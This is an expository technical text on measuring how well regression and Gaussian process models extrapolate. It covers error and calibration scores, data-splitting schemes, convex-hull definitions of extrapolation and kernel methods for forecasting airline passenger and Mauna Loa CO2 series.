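Studies with many inputs often report R² instead, which is 1 minus the ratio of the MSE to the variance of the test outputs. It equals 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the mean of the test data, which a forecaster does not know in advance. On the airline test years, repeating the 1956 values gives an R² of −0.59, and adding average growth raises it to 0.86.

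A model can have a high R² without having found the rule that generated the data. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TabularMath*, used school and competition mathematics problems to build 114 tables in which a short program computes the output column from the input columns. They point out that a predictor whose answer is always one too high gets every whole-number answer wrong, yet its R² is 1 − 1/σ², where σ² is the variance of the outputs, so its R² is nearly 1 if the outputs vary a lot. In their harder test, where the outputs are larger than those in training, the pretrained network TabPFN v2.5 reached a median R² of 0.76 on the 100 school-level tables but gave the exact answer to only 7.8% of the questions. PySR, a program that searches for formulas, got 76.1% exactly right from the same rows. Exact answers are a better test than R² of whether a model has found a noise-free rule,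 but no model could pass that test on noisy data like passenger counts.

### Scoring the uncertainty band

The MSE uses only the centre of a forecast. A model such as a Gaussian process also gives a standard deviation $s_t$ around its mean $\mu_t$, and the test log-likelihood scores both. For a Gaussian forecast it is the average over the test points of

$$\log p(y_t) = -\tfrac12\log(2\pi s_t^2) - \frac{(y_t-\mu_t)^2}{2s_t^2}.$$

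The first term penalises a wide band, and the second penalises errors that are large compared with the band. For a given error, the score is highest when $s_t$ equals the size of the error, so both overconfidence and excessive caution lower it.

The seasonal-naive forecast can also be given an uncertainty band. The root-mean-square change from one year to the next in the training data is 32.7 thousand. This can be used as the standard deviation for all four test years, or it can grow with the square root of the number of years ahead, as it would if yearly changes were independent. Both versions have an MSE of 9,565 because their central forecasts are identical. The test log-likelihood is −8.9 for the constant band and −6.3 for the widening band, so the widening band is clearly better.

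Coverage is the fraction of observations that fall inside the band, and a 95% band should contain about 95% of them:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=1}^{h}\mathbf{1}\{\,l_t \le y_t \le u_t\,\},$$

where $l_t$ and $u_t$ are the band's lower and upper limits, and the indicator is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The constant band of ±64 thousand contains 22 of the 48 months, or 46%. It catches all of 1957 and ten months of 1958, then misses every month afterwards. The widening band contains 77%, but only 4 of the 12 months in 1960.

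Coverage does not account for the width of the prediction band, so a uselessly wide band can reach any target. It is also a noisy measure on one stretch of time, because errors in neighbouring months tend to have the same cause. Forty-eight misses in a row after an unforeseen boom would be closer to one failure than to 48. With the log-likelihood, one confident mistake can dominate the average. The value also depends on the units, so counting single passengers instead of thousands would lower every score by log 1,000, or about 6.9, and only differences between models on the same data are meaningful.

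Scores inside and outside the training range should be reported separately, since an average over both can hide an uncertainty band that fails outside the range. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) does this in one-dimensional experiments where the true function is known. The training inputs come from an interval around zero, and the test inputs cover that interval and the region beyond it. The paper reports each measure for both regions, along with the difference between them. It also plots squared errors against predicted variances for each region. If a model is well calibrated, its squared errors should match its predicted variances on average in both plots.

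### Splitting data with many inputs

Some data, such as a table of house prices, have no time order to split on. Sun and colleagues split such data for their extrapolation tests along the top principal component, the direction in input space along which the data vary most. If floor area and number of rooms rise together, that direction is roughly the size of the house. The researchers sorted the points by position along this direction, trained on the middle thirteen fifteenths, and held out the lowest and highest fifteenths. In the house example, a model would learn from medium-sized houses and predict the prices of the smallest and largest.

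"Differentiable Compositional Kernel Learning for Gaussian Processes" compares three kernels on public data sets: the squared exponential, the spectral mixture kernel, and the paper's own neural kernel network. The spectral mixture kernel adds up several waves of different frequencies, each of which fades with distance. The table shows the root mean squared error on random splits and then on the principal-component split.

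| Data set | Points | Squared exponential | Spectral mixture | Neural kernel network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 506 | 2.75 → 6.39 | 2.98 → 8.60 | 2.51 → 4.66 |
| Concrete | 1,031 | 4.69 → 8.53 | 3.73 → 7.59 | 3.69 → 6.24 |
| Energy | 768 | 0.471 → 0.974 | 0.316 → 0.447 | 0.254 → 0.459 |
| Kin8nm | 8,192 | 0.068 → 0.093 | 0.061 → 0.065 | 0.067 → 0.086 |
| Power plant | 9,568 | 3.01 → 4.77 | 2.78 → 3.93 | 2.68 → 3.74 |
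| Wine | 1,599 | 0.597 → 0.701 | 0.579 → 0.660 | 0.523 → 0.650 |
| Yacht | 308 | 0.447 → 1.190 | 0.436 → 1.736 | 0.305 → 0.528 |

Every error in the table rose, by as little as 7% for the spectral mixture kernel on Kin8nm and by a factor of four for the same kernel on Yacht. The neural kernel network had the lowest error on both splits for five of the seven data sets. The spectral mixture kernel narrowly overtook it on the harder split of Energy and had the lowest error on both splits of Kin8nm. On an eighth data set, Naval, all three kernels' errors round to zero, but the neural kernel network had the worst log-likelihood on the harder split, at 6.4 against 7.2 for the squared exponential and 9.0 for the spectral mixture.

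The Yacht results are weak evidence that extrapolation can reverse a ranking found by interpolation. The spectral mixture kernel was far behind the squared exponential on the principal-component split, but its lead on random splits was only 0.011, with reported uncertainties of 0.07 to 0.08. By test log-likelihood the reversal went the other way, with the squared exponential slightly ahead on random splits and the spectral mixture slightly ahead on the principal-component split.

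The two columns differ in more than the location of the test points. The random-split figures are averages over ten divisions that each held out 10% of the data, while the principal-component figures come from a single division, with about 41 test points for Yacht. Sun and colleagues also fixed the number of waves in the spectral mixture kernel at four for the random splits. For the principal-component split, they chose between one and four using a validation set split off by the same method. That was sensible, but it means the kernel was not quite the same in both columns.

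The method finds the direction in which the inputs vary most, but the output may not depend on that direction, and the results cannot show whether it does. If the output is flat along it, the test is easy, and a model can pass without having learned anything about the part of the function that matters. The choice of direction also depends on how the modeller scales the inputs, since an input with a large numerical spread can dominate it.

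### What counts as outside

For data with many inputs, the most direct counterpart of the training interval is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points with nonnegative weights. For points on a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In a principal-component split, the test points lie outside the hull, barring ties, because no weighted average of the training points can be further along the component than the most extreme training point.

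However, points from a random split may also lie outside the hull. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) defined extrapolation as prediction outside the hull and noted that high-dimensional data then require it even when test and training points come from the same distribution. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) used this observation to challenge the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation in general.

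A short calculation supports their point. Suppose there are N training points and one new point in d dimensions, and every coordinate is an independent standard normal variable. The new point lies about √d from the centre. Along the direction from the centre to the new point, the training points' positions are also standard normal, and the largest of them is about √(2 ln N). If √d is larger than that, the new point lies beyond every training point in that direction and so is outside the hull. For a million training points, √(2 ln N) is about 5.3, so about 28 dimensions are enough. For points spread evenly through a ball, Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that a new point will probably fall outside the hull if there are fewer than about 2^(d/2)/d training points, which is 11 trillion for d = 100.

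Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. The share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially with the number of pixels considered, on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR) and ImageNet. The share also fell as they considered more of a trained image network's internal features instead of pixels. With 10 of the network's 512 features, 90 to 95% of the test images were inside, and with 30, between 0 and 14% were. Since image classifiers work well on these test sets, they concluded that the models are always extrapolating and that the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is a poor indicator of how well they will perform.

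Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepted the geometry but not the conclusion drawn from it. Points in a high-dimensional space can vary along a curve, and a new point between two neighbours on that curve is an ordinary case of interpolation, even though it lies off the straight line between them and so outside their hull. To look for hidden coordinates like position along such a curve, Bonnasse-Gahot trained classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compressed the 128 values in their last hidden layer with an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a few units and reconstructs it. Eight units, and sometimes four, were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy. In those coordinates, almost all the test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

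This reply is only partly convincing, because with tens of thousands of training points in four dimensions, nearly any new point would be inside their hull. Balestriero and colleagues had also warned that compression can lose the relevant information. They used eight common methods to reduce the corners of a high-dimensional cube to two dimensions. Each corner is outside the hull of the others, but in the resulting pictures many appeared to be surrounded by other corners.

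With 16 coordinates, about half the test images were inside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could also compare how well hull membership and distance to the nearest training image predicted whether the classifier was right. Distance was a much better predictor. The classifier was usually right on images outside the hull but close to a training image, and more likely to be wrong on images inside the hull but far from any training image. If this holds, a benchmark should report how far its test points are from the training data, and whether they fall inside the hull matters little once there are many inputs.

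Test data described as out-of-distribution, meaning that they come from a different population than the training data, are often close to the training data by this standard. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024, published in *Communications Materials* in 2025), Li, Rubungo and colleagues ran more than 700 out-of-distribution tests. For each test, they removed one group of materials from the training data, such as all compounds containing a certain element or all crystals with a certain symmetry, and had models predict the missing group's formation energy. In one database, a graph neural network reached an R² above 0.95 on 85% of the tests that left out an element, and boosted decision trees, a much simpler method, did so on 68%.

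To find out why the tests were so easy, Li and colleagues used the models' own representations to map the materials to two dimensions, then measured how dense the training data was around each test material. In one test, models were trained on materials with up to four elements and tested on materials with five or more. Earlier work had presented success at this as a striking ability of large models, but 92% of the test materials were in regions well covered by the training data. When oxygen was the element left out of training, 87% of the test materials fell outside the well-covered regions, and the R² for them was close to zero.

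More training data reduced the error on the five-element test, as one expects for interpolation. For hydrogen compounds in a database of about a million entries, increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million examples made the error five times larger. This difference supports Li and colleagues' classification, which otherwise depends on an arbitrary density threshold and on the kind of two-dimensional map that Balestriero and colleagues distrust. Li and colleagues acknowledge that density does not perfectly track error.

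The harder test of Cheng and colleagues sorts the rows of each table by output and holds out the highest fifth. In samples of 128 rows, 96% of the test rows have an output above every training output, but 82% of them have every main input inside its training range. The same prediction can therefore be extrapolation when judged by the output and interpolation when judged by the main inputs.

Checking the range of each input separately can miss extrapolation, though. Suppose a total is price times quantity, both between 1 and 10, and the training data contains all totals up to 50. The rows 7 × 8 = 56 and 9 × 9 = 81 both have unseen totals, but their prices and quantities are within the training range. The point (7, 8) lies on the line between the training points (5, 10) and (10, 5), while (9, 9) lies outside the convex hull of the training points. The row 9 × 9 is much harder for a model that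 smooths between neighbours, but a model that has learned to multiply will get both right. PySR indeed did almost as well on rows with an input out of range (70% exact) as on the others (76%).

Since none of these definitions covers every case, some recent designs vary inputs and outputs separately. *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (2026) compares a random split with three others. One tests the model on new structural groups whose property values are within the training range, and another on familiar groups whose values are beyond it. The hardest simulates the search for an unknown material that outperforms all known ones. The study also keeps materials with the same host composition together when dividing the data, so near-duplicates cannot end up in both the training and test sets.

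### Graded splits in FLUXtrapolation

*FLUXtrapolation* (Fries, Jung and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests models at increasing degrees of extrapolation. The data, from 2015 to 2022, come from 207 towers around the world that measured the exchange of carbon and water between ecosystems and the air. A model has to predict the hourly exchange from 13 inputs, including air temperature, sunlight and satellite readings of the vegetation. The towers are concentrated in Europe and North America, and the practical aim is to estimate the exchange in places without them.

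The mildest split trains on 2015 to 2018 and tests on 2019 to 2022 at the same sites. The next holds out 40 randomly chosen sites, and the last holds out the 40 sites with the highest average temperature. To check that the splits differ, Fries and colleagues trained a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. Higher accuracy means the two sets are further apart, and the classifier's accuracy rose from the first split to the last.

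They separately measured whether the relationship between inputs and output had changed. They fitted a model to the training data and compared its error on held-out training data with its error on the test data, after weighting the test points so that their inputs were distributed like those in training. If the relationship is the same, the two errors should be about equal. The table gives the percentage by which the test error was larger.

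| Quantity | Later years, same sites | Random new sites | Hottest sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water loss | 14.1% | 7.5% | 21.1% |
| Photosynthesis | 13.5% | 16.6% | 2.4% |
| Net carbon exchange | 9.1% | 9.2% | 3.2% |

These figures do not follow the order of the splits. Forecasting later years at a known site introduces hardly any new input values, but the relationship between inputs and outputs had changed, perhaps because of soil conditions or other factors missing from the inputs. An error there does not show that the model learned the wrong curve, since the right curve for 2018 may be wrong for 2020. The estimates depend somewhat on the weighting, and with a different reference distribution the figures for the hottest sites rise to 8.0% for photosynthesis and 7.0% for net carbon exchange.

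Fries and colleagues compute the error for each site separately and report the median and the 90th percentile, because an average over all hours can hide a few sites where a model fails. On the hottest sites, they compared an ordinary neural network with one trained using Group DRO, a method designed to protect against bad cases by concentrating on the worst-predicted group of training data. The median weekly errors for water loss were close, at 0.027 mm per hour for the ordinary network and 0.030 for Group DRO, but the 90th-percentile errors were 0.040 and 0.073.

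The benchmark also scores the same predictions as weekly averages, seasonal cycles and differences between years. No method predicted the differences between years at new sites much better than a constant would. So a model could do well on hourly data by following the daily and seasonal cycles without capturing why one year differs from the next. The summary score is 1 minus the ratio of the model's error to linear regression's, so a model that only matches linear regression scores 0. The best methods scored 0.17 on the 90th-percentile errors for water loss.

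Even the hardest split only partly tests extrapolation in temperature. The held-out sites are the hottest on average, but many of their hours are no warmer than a summer afternoon at a cooler training site. The split's default validation set consists of randomly chosen training sites, which resemble the second split more than the third. Fries and colleagues let users replace this set, and note that the benchmark in effect compares pairs of a model and a validation strategy. A model that scores poorly on the hottest sites may therefore have been able to extrapolate well with settings that validation did not favor.

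## Gaussian process forecasts of airline passengers and atmospheric CO2

The airline and Mauna Loa series have a single input, time, so it is clear which months lie outside the training range. Researchers have tried many kernels on both series, some built by hand and some found by a program. All are attempts to overcome the failure of the squared exponential, the kernel most people try first, to extrapolate.

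### Why the squared exponential forecast returns to the average

In the formula for the forecast mean, the column $\boldsymbol{\alpha} = (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}$ depends only on the training data, so it is the same for every date one might want to forecast. With a squared exponential kernel, the forecast for date $x_*$ is

$$\mu_* = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x_*-x_i)^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

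This is a sum of bell-shaped bumps, one on each training month, all with the same width ℓ. Inside the training range the bumps overlap, and with suitable heights $\alpha_i$ they can add up to almost any smooth curve, which explains the good fit. No bump has its centre beyond the last month, so the forecast there consists only of the tails of earlier bumps. The tails fall off quickly:

| Distance from a training month | ½ℓ | ℓ | 2ℓ | 3ℓ | 4ℓ |
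|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.011 | 0.0003 |

Three length-scales past the last month of data, the observations have almost no effect on the forecast. It returns to the prior mean, usually set to the mean of the training data, and its uncertainty band is as wide as it was before any observation.

Fitting the yearly cycle requires a length-scale of two or three months, and the forecast then returns to the average in well under a year. A length-scale of several years would delay this return, but the model would then fit only the trend and treat the cycle as noise.

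Wilson and Adams (2013), in *Gaussian Process Kernels for Pattern Discovery and Extrapolation*, compared four standard kernels with their own spectral mixture kernel on both series. They trained on the first 200 months of the CO2 record and forecast the remaining 301, about 25 years. For the airline series, they trained on the 96 months to December 1956 and forecast the next 48. The Matérn kernel resembles the squared exponential but allows rougher curves, and the rational quadratic kernel averages squared exponentials of many length-scales. The log-likelihoods are totals over the test months, and higher is better.

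| Kernel | CO2, MSE | CO2, log-likelihood | Airline, MSE | Airline, log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 1,200 | −320 | 43,000 | −260 |
| Matérn | 1,200 | −240 | 37,000 | −240 |
| Rational quadratic | 980 | −100 | 4,200 | −280 |
| Periodic | 1,200 | −1,800 | 46,000 | −370 |
| Spectral mixture | 9.5 | 170 | 460 | −190 |

On the 200 CO2 training months, all five kernels gave essentially the same predictions, which closely matched the data. On the following 301 months, a typical error was about 35 ppm for the squared exponential and 3 ppm for the spectral mixture. This difference was not visible in the training fit. The training data may still have contained some evidence about which kernel to choose, since the marginal likelihood scores one-step forecasts as well as closeness of fit and would probably have favoured a kernel with a yearly cycle.

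On the airline data, the squared exponential kernel's MSE was 43,000, close to the 45,942 from predicting the training average for every month. The rational quadratic's MSE was about ten times smaller because its correlation fades more slowly. With its shape parameter set to 1, the correlation at three length-scales is still 0.18. The rational quadratic extended the trend but missed much of the cycle. Although its squared error was nine times smaller than the Matérn kernel's, its log-likelihood was worse, so its uncertainty band must have been too narrow for the errors it made.

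The spectral mixture kernel's advantage on the airline series looks smaller against a better baseline. For the same 48 months, adding average yearly growth to the 1956 values gives an MSE of 845, compared with 460 for the spectral mixture. Wilson and Adams compared their kernel only with single kernels. Neither the periodic kernel nor the squared exponential could have represented both the trend and the periodic pattern alone, and a sum of a trend kernel and a periodic kernel was already a familiar alternative.

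### A kernel built by hand for CO2

Rasmussen and Williams had solved the problem of the single length-scale in their textbook by adding several kernels together. As Wilson and Adams recount, they looked at the CO2 curve and identified a long-term rise, a yearly cycle that might slowly drift away from exact repetition, medium-term irregularities, and noise. They then wrote a kernel for each. In the standard formulas that Duvenaud and colleagues list, and with $d = x - x'$ measured in years, a kernel with these four parts is

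$$k = a^2 e^{-d^2/2\ell_a^2} \;+\; b^2 e^{-d^2/2\ell_b^2}\, e^{-2\sin^2(\pi d)/s^2} \;+\; c^2\left(1+\frac{d^2}{2\nu\ell_c^2}\right)^{-\nu} \;+\; \sigma^2\,\mathbf{1}\{x=x'\}.$$

The first term is a squared exponential with a length-scale $\ell_a$ of decades. If $\ell_a$ is 50 years, the correlation after 25 years is still 0.88, so the forecast keeps rising for a long time before it turns back towards the average.

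The second term produces the yearly cycle. The factor with the sine equals 1 whenever two dates are a whole number of years apart, so each May resembles every other May. The factor in front lets this resemblance fade over a time $\ell_b$, because plants and seasons change and the cycle in 2000 may differ from the one in 1960. Without that factor, the cycle would repeat exactly forever. The constant $s$ sets how complicated the shape of one cycle can be.

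The rational quadratic term accounts for irregularities that last a few years. It contributes little to a forecast 25 years ahead because its correlation has mostly faded by then. Without it, though, the trend term would have to follow every slow fluctuation in the record, which would shorten its length-scale and make the forecast return to the average sooner. The last term is measurement noise, which adds to the variance of each month's value but not to the covariance between months.

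Because the kernel is a sum of terms, the forecast is also a sum of curves, one for each term. Replacing $\mathbf{k}_*$ in the forecast formula with the values of a single term gives that term's curve, so the modeller can plot the trend, the cycle and the irregularities separately and check whether each looks plausible.

Wilson and Adams objected that in this approach a human makes all the interesting discoveries, and the Gaussian process only smooths. They also pointed out that Rasmussen and Williams had found the patterns by looking at the whole curve, including the 301 months on which Wilson and Adams later tested their own kernel. A good forecast of those months from the hand-built kernel would therefore be weaker evidence than an equally good forecast from a method that had used only the first 200 months.

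### Spectral mixture kernels

Wilson and Adams built their kernel from frequencies. A kernel is stationary if its value depends only on the gap $\tau = x - x'$. By Bochner's theorem, the stationary kernels are exactly the functions that one can make by adding up waves with nonnegative weights. For a kernel with real values,

$$k(\tau) = \int S(s)\cos(2\pi s\tau)\,ds,$$

where the spectral density S(s) is the weight on frequency s. Choosing a stationary kernel is therefore the same as choosing S.

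For the squared exponential, S is a bell curve centred on frequency zero with standard deviation $1/(2\pi\ell)$, so it gives most weight to the slowest waves and has no peak at one cycle per year. Adding more squared exponentials does not create one, since their bell curves are all centred on zero.

The remedy is to move the bell curve. Let $\phi(s)$ be a normal density with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let S be the average of $\phi(s)$ and its mirror image $\phi(-s)$, because the spectral density of a real kernel must be symmetric. The integral of a normal density against a wave has a known value:

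$$\int \phi(s)\,e^{2\pi i s\tau}\,ds = e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2\tau^2}\,e^{2\pi i\mu\tau}.$$

The mirror image gives the same expression with −μ in place of μ. Averaging the two cancels the imaginary parts and leaves

$$k(\tau) = e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2\tau^2}\cos(2\pi\mu\tau).$$

A spectral mixture kernel is a sum of Q such terms, each with its own weight, mean and width. The mean is the frequency of a cycle, and the width determines how quickly the cycle's correlation decays. Since sums of Gaussians can approximate any density, a mixture with enough terms can approximate any stationary kernel.

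A cycle of one year has μ = 1 per year. At gaps of whole years the cosine equals 1, so the correlation between two Januaries depends only on the width of the peak:

| Width of the yearly peak (cycles per year) | 1 year apart | 10 years apart | 25 years apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.998 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.007 | below 10⁻¹³ |
| Squared exponential, ℓ = 0.2 years | 0.000004 | 0 | 0 |

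With a narrow spectral peak, a January ten years past the data still has a correlation of 0.99 with the last observed January. Its correlation with a July is strongly negative, which none of the standard stationary kernels in the textbook allows. If the peak is wide, the seasonal cycle fades from the forecast within a decade. The 200 training months span less than 17 years, so they provide no direct evidence of how well the cycle stays in phase over 25 years. That part of the forecast relies on the assumed bell shape of the peak.

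Wilson and Adams used ten terms for each series and chose the parameters by marginal likelihood. For both series, three of the ten weights shrank to almost zero, because unneeded terms raise the complexity penalty without improving the fit. The CO2 kernel had a sharp peak at the yearly cycle and further peaks at periods of 6, 4, 3 and 1 months. The 95% band contained the CO2 measurements throughout the test period.

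The CO2 kernel forecast 25 years of monthly values accurately, even though its frequency for the yearly cycle was about thirteen times too high. The peak lay near 1.08 cycles per month, whereas one cycle per year is 0.083 per month. The two frequencies are indistinguishable on monthly data, because a wave that completes one extra full turn between measurements has the same value at every measurement. Wilson and Adams recognised this, called it harmless for their predictions, and noted that restricting the frequencies would prevent it. It would matter for a forecast in the middle of a month, because half a month from an observation the fast wave has a correlation of −0.97 and the slow one has +0.97.

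The airline trend has a similar explanation. The largest peak lay at 0.00148 cycles per month, which is a wave with a period of about 56 years. The eight training years and four test years cover only a small part of this wave, where it looks like a steady rise. A stationary kernel cannot represent a rise that never ends, because the spread of its curves is the same at every date, but a four-year test cannot distinguish this wave from a true upward trend.

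Wilson and Adams also tested the method in two smaller experiments where the answer is known. In one, they added three copies of sin(πx)/(πx), centred at −10, 0 and 10, and removed the stretch from −4.5 to 4.5. From the remaining 700 points, the spectral mixture kernel filled in the missing peak almost perfectly, with an MSE of 0.000045. The standard kernels had MSEs between 0.05 and 0.16 and were reasonable only within half a unit of the data. The missing stretch lies inside the training range, so this was strictly interpolation, but the gap was far too wide to fill by smoothing alone.

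In the other experiment, they drew 100 points from a process with a known Matérn kernel. The spectral mixture kernel reached a log marginal likelihood of −133, compared with −138 for the Matérn kernel that generated the data and −140 for the squared exponential. A flexible kernel with adjustable parameters can therefore beat the true one by this criterion, so a higher marginal likelihood does not prove that a kernel is correct. This mattered little here because the curves were close.

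### Searching over sums and products

Duvenaud and colleagues automated what Rasmussen and Williams had done by hand. Their program works with four base kernels: the squared exponential (SE), the periodic (PER), the linear (LIN) and the rational quadratic (RQ). It can change an expression in three ways:

- replace any part S by S + B, where B is a base kernel
- replace any part S by S × B
- replace any base kernel by another

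Repeating these steps can produce any expression made of sums and products of the four kernels. Adding a kernel adds an independent component to the curve. Multiplying by SE makes a pattern local, so PER × SE gives a cycle whose shape drifts over time.

The search is greedy. It fits all the base kernels, keeps the one with the best score, applies every possible change to it, fits all the results, keeps the best, and so on for ten rounds. The score should be the marginal likelihood averaged over the kernel's parameters, which has no formula. Duvenaud and colleagues therefore approximated it with the Bayesian information criterion,

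$$\log p(\mathbf{y}\mid\hat\theta) - \frac{m}{2}\log n,$$

where $\hat\theta$ are the best parameter values, m is their number and n is the number of observations. A periodic kernel has three parameters: a scale, a period and a smoothness. With the 144 airline months, adding one has to raise the log-likelihood by at least 7.5 to be worthwhile.

On the Mauna Loa record, the kernel search first chose a locally smooth curve, which forecast poorly. Adding a periodic component improved the forecast, and by the third round the kernel had captured most of the relevant structure. After ten rounds it consisted of a long-term trend, a yearly cycle and medium-term deviations, the same components that Rasmussen and Williams had chosen by eye. On the airline series, the search found similar components, with a nearly straight trend and a cycle whose amplitude grows linearly.

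In the learning curves for the airline series, Gaussian processes with only an SE or only a PER kernel missed the long-term trend at every training length. Duvenaud and colleagues attribute this to the marginal likelihood, which was highest at parameter values that captured only short-term structure. An SE kernel with a long length-scale could have followed the trend, but it would have fitted the individual months worse and so had a lower marginal likelihood. Kernels that combined SE and PER could fit both the trend and the months.

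The true kernel of the airline series is unknown, so Duvenaud and colleagues also tested the search on artificial data. They drew 300 points from each of seven known kernels, with one to four inputs, and added noise at three levels. When the signal was ten times as strong as the noise, the search returned the exact expression in four of the seven cases. Two of the misses replaced an RQ part with SE or left it out, and the third added two unnecessary linear factors. When signal and noise were equally strong, the search found the exact expression only for LIN × PER. At that level it also returned SE × PER for data from SE + RQ, and forecasts from that kernel would extend a cycle that the true kernel does not contain. When the noise was ten times as strong as the signal, the search never found the exact expression and usually returned a simpler kernel or none.

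The third real series, the sun's yearly output from 1610 to 2011, shows the limits of the grammar. The usual cycle almost disappears from 1645 to 1715, and no short expression in SE, PER, LIN and RQ describes a cycle that stops for 70 years and resumes. The search still found the cycle, and the forecast's uncertainty band widened quickly past the end of the data, which is sensible because the cycle had already been interrupted once.

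A greedy search also returns a single expression, even though others may score nearly as well and give different forecasts. *Probabilistic Seasonality* (2026) instead assigns probabilities to the expressions in such a grammar, treating a model's structure as uncertain in the same way as its parameters.

### Growing swings

In the raw airline counts, the gap between the highest and lowest months was 44 thousand in 1949, 142 thousand in 1956 and 232 thousand in 1960. A kernel needs a product to represent this. Suppose g(x) is a random curve with kernel PER, so it repeats every year. If the modeller adds a random straight line, the kernel is PER + LIN and the swings are the same size in every year. If the modeller multiplies g(x) by the line (x − c), the covariance of the result at two dates is

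$$(x-c)(x'-c)\,k_{\text{PER}}(x,x'),$$

which is a linear kernel times a periodic one. The curves of LIN × PER are cycles whose height grows in proportion to the time since c.

A model that predicted the 1960 average exactly but kept the 1956 seasonal cycle would put July 1960 about 61 thousand passengers too low and November about 29 thousand too high. Extending a straight line through the July–November gaps of 1949 and 1956 gives a gap of 198 thousand for 1960, much closer to the actual 232 thousand but still too small. An alternative is to take logarithms first, as in the airline model, because the trend and seasonal cycle can then be added.

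A stationary kernel cannot represent LIN × PER because it has the same variance at every date, while the variance of LIN × PER changes over time. It can still imitate growing swings for a while by adding waves of nearly equal frequency that gradually come into phase. The spectral mixture kernel, which is stationary, could therefore have reached its MSE of 460 on the airline series with the wrong explanation of why the swings grow.

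### The neural kernel network

Sun and colleagues replaced the search with a trained network. For the time series, it starts with eight base kernels, two each of SE, PER, LIN and RQ, followed by layers of eight weighted sums, four products, four weighted sums, two products and a final sum. The network can form LIN × PER by putting nearly all the weight in one sum on LIN and in another on PER, then multiplying the two sums in the next layer. Each weight is log(1 + eᵃ) for an unrestricted number a, which keeps it positive. Training adjusts all 111 parameters together over 20,000 small steps.

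Sun and colleagues compared their network with Duvenaud's search and with a plain sum of SE, PER, LIN and constant kernels. On the airline series, all three extended the upward trend and the cycle. The plain sum missed the growing amplitude because it contained no PER × LIN, while the network and the search fitted the training points perfectly and produced sensible forecasts. They plotted these forecasts without reporting errors, so the time series only support ranking the plain sum below the other two. Their measured errors come from tabular data with many inputs, including the principal-component split.

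The speed gain is much better documented. The search has to fit every candidate separately, and the number of candidates grows with the length of the expression. A single base kernel has 11 possible changes, and an expression of two base kernels has 30, counting duplicates.

| Series | Search (seconds) | Neural kernel network (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 6,147 | 201 | 31 |
| Mauna Loa | 51,065 | 576 | 89 |
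| Solar irradiance | 37,716 | 962 | 39 |

The network is faster than the search but has less protection against overfitting. The search penalises each parameter it adds. The network maximises the marginal likelihood without such a penalty. The marginal likelihood averages over the curves that a kernel allows but not over the 111 numbers that define the kernel, and the whole airline series has only 144 observations. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that the network's result is harder to interpret, because its final kernel expands into a long polynomial in the base kernels, whereas the search returns an expression that a person can read term by term.

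### Starting values and repeat experiments

The marginal likelihood usually has many local peaks, and a method that climbs from a given starting point stops at the nearest one. Duvenaud and colleagues warn that multiples of a cycle's true period are often local peaks, because data that repeat every 12 months also repeat every 24 and 36. Their program keeps the parameters it has already fitted and restarts only the new ones from several random values, which helps but does not guarantee the best solution.

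Wilson and Adams gave the standard kernels starting values that suited the data, based on features visible in the plots, and gave their own kernel random ones. This favoured the standard kernels, which makes the large gap more convincing. Wilson and Adams also argued that the factor $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2\tau^2}$ smooths the marginal likelihood as a function of the frequencies, so random starts succeed more often.

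Lee, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Model Discovery via Multi-modal & Multi-step Pipeline*, show examples in which the same kernel expression succeeded or failed depending on its starting parameter values. When those values were random, the optimiser often found poor parameters and the forecast failed, even though the kernel's structure was adequate. A bad forecast in an extrapolation test may therefore come from the optimiser, and a researcher who sees only the error could wrongly reject the right kind of kernel.

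Later work supports parts of the original results. Loper, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *A General Linear-Time Inference Method for Gaussian Processes on One Dimension*, used a closely related family of kernels that can also approximate any well-behaved stationary kernel. They trained on Mauna Loa data from before 1980 and after 2000, then predicted the 20 years between and 20 more past the end. The model was given no information about seasons but produced the right number of yearly peaks in the gap. Random starting values were good enough throughout their experiments. The evidence is a plot, though, and the gap had data on both sides, so the experiment does not repeat Wilson and Adams's test. Sun and colleagues obtained plausible forecasts when they ran Duvenaud's search on the three series, but their paper and Duvenaud's share an author, Roger Grosse.

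### Kernels proposed by language and vision models

Lee and colleagues replaced the fixed search rules with a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. In each round, the model writes and runs code to plot the data, the current fit and its residuals. It then proposes new sums and products of base kernels, along with starting values for parameters such as the length of a cycle. In a second call, a vision-language model scores a plot of each fitted kernel, extended by 20% on both sides, for how closely it resembles the data and how well it continues the same pattern beyond them. The final score combines these scores with the Bayesian information criterion.

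They held out a tenth of each series for testing, about 14 months for the airline data, and reported the root mean squared error. The errors were evidently computed on rescaled data, since 0.05 in the original units would be only about fifty passengers. In the table, the Automatic Statistician is the later name of Duvenaud's search, BoxLM is an earlier system that uses a language model to propose kernels in one step, and Prophet is Facebook's forecasting program.

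| Method | Airline, training | Airline, test | Mauna Loa, training | Mauna Loa, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 0.070 | 0.143 | 0.032 | 0.078 |
| ARIMA | 0.251 | 0.158 | 0.300 | 0.179 |
| Prophet | 0.253 | 0.165 | 0.300 | 0.085 |
| Automatic Statistician | 0.006 | 0.200 | 0.003 | 0.073 |
| BoxLM | 0.011 | 0.285 | 0.003 | 0.531 |
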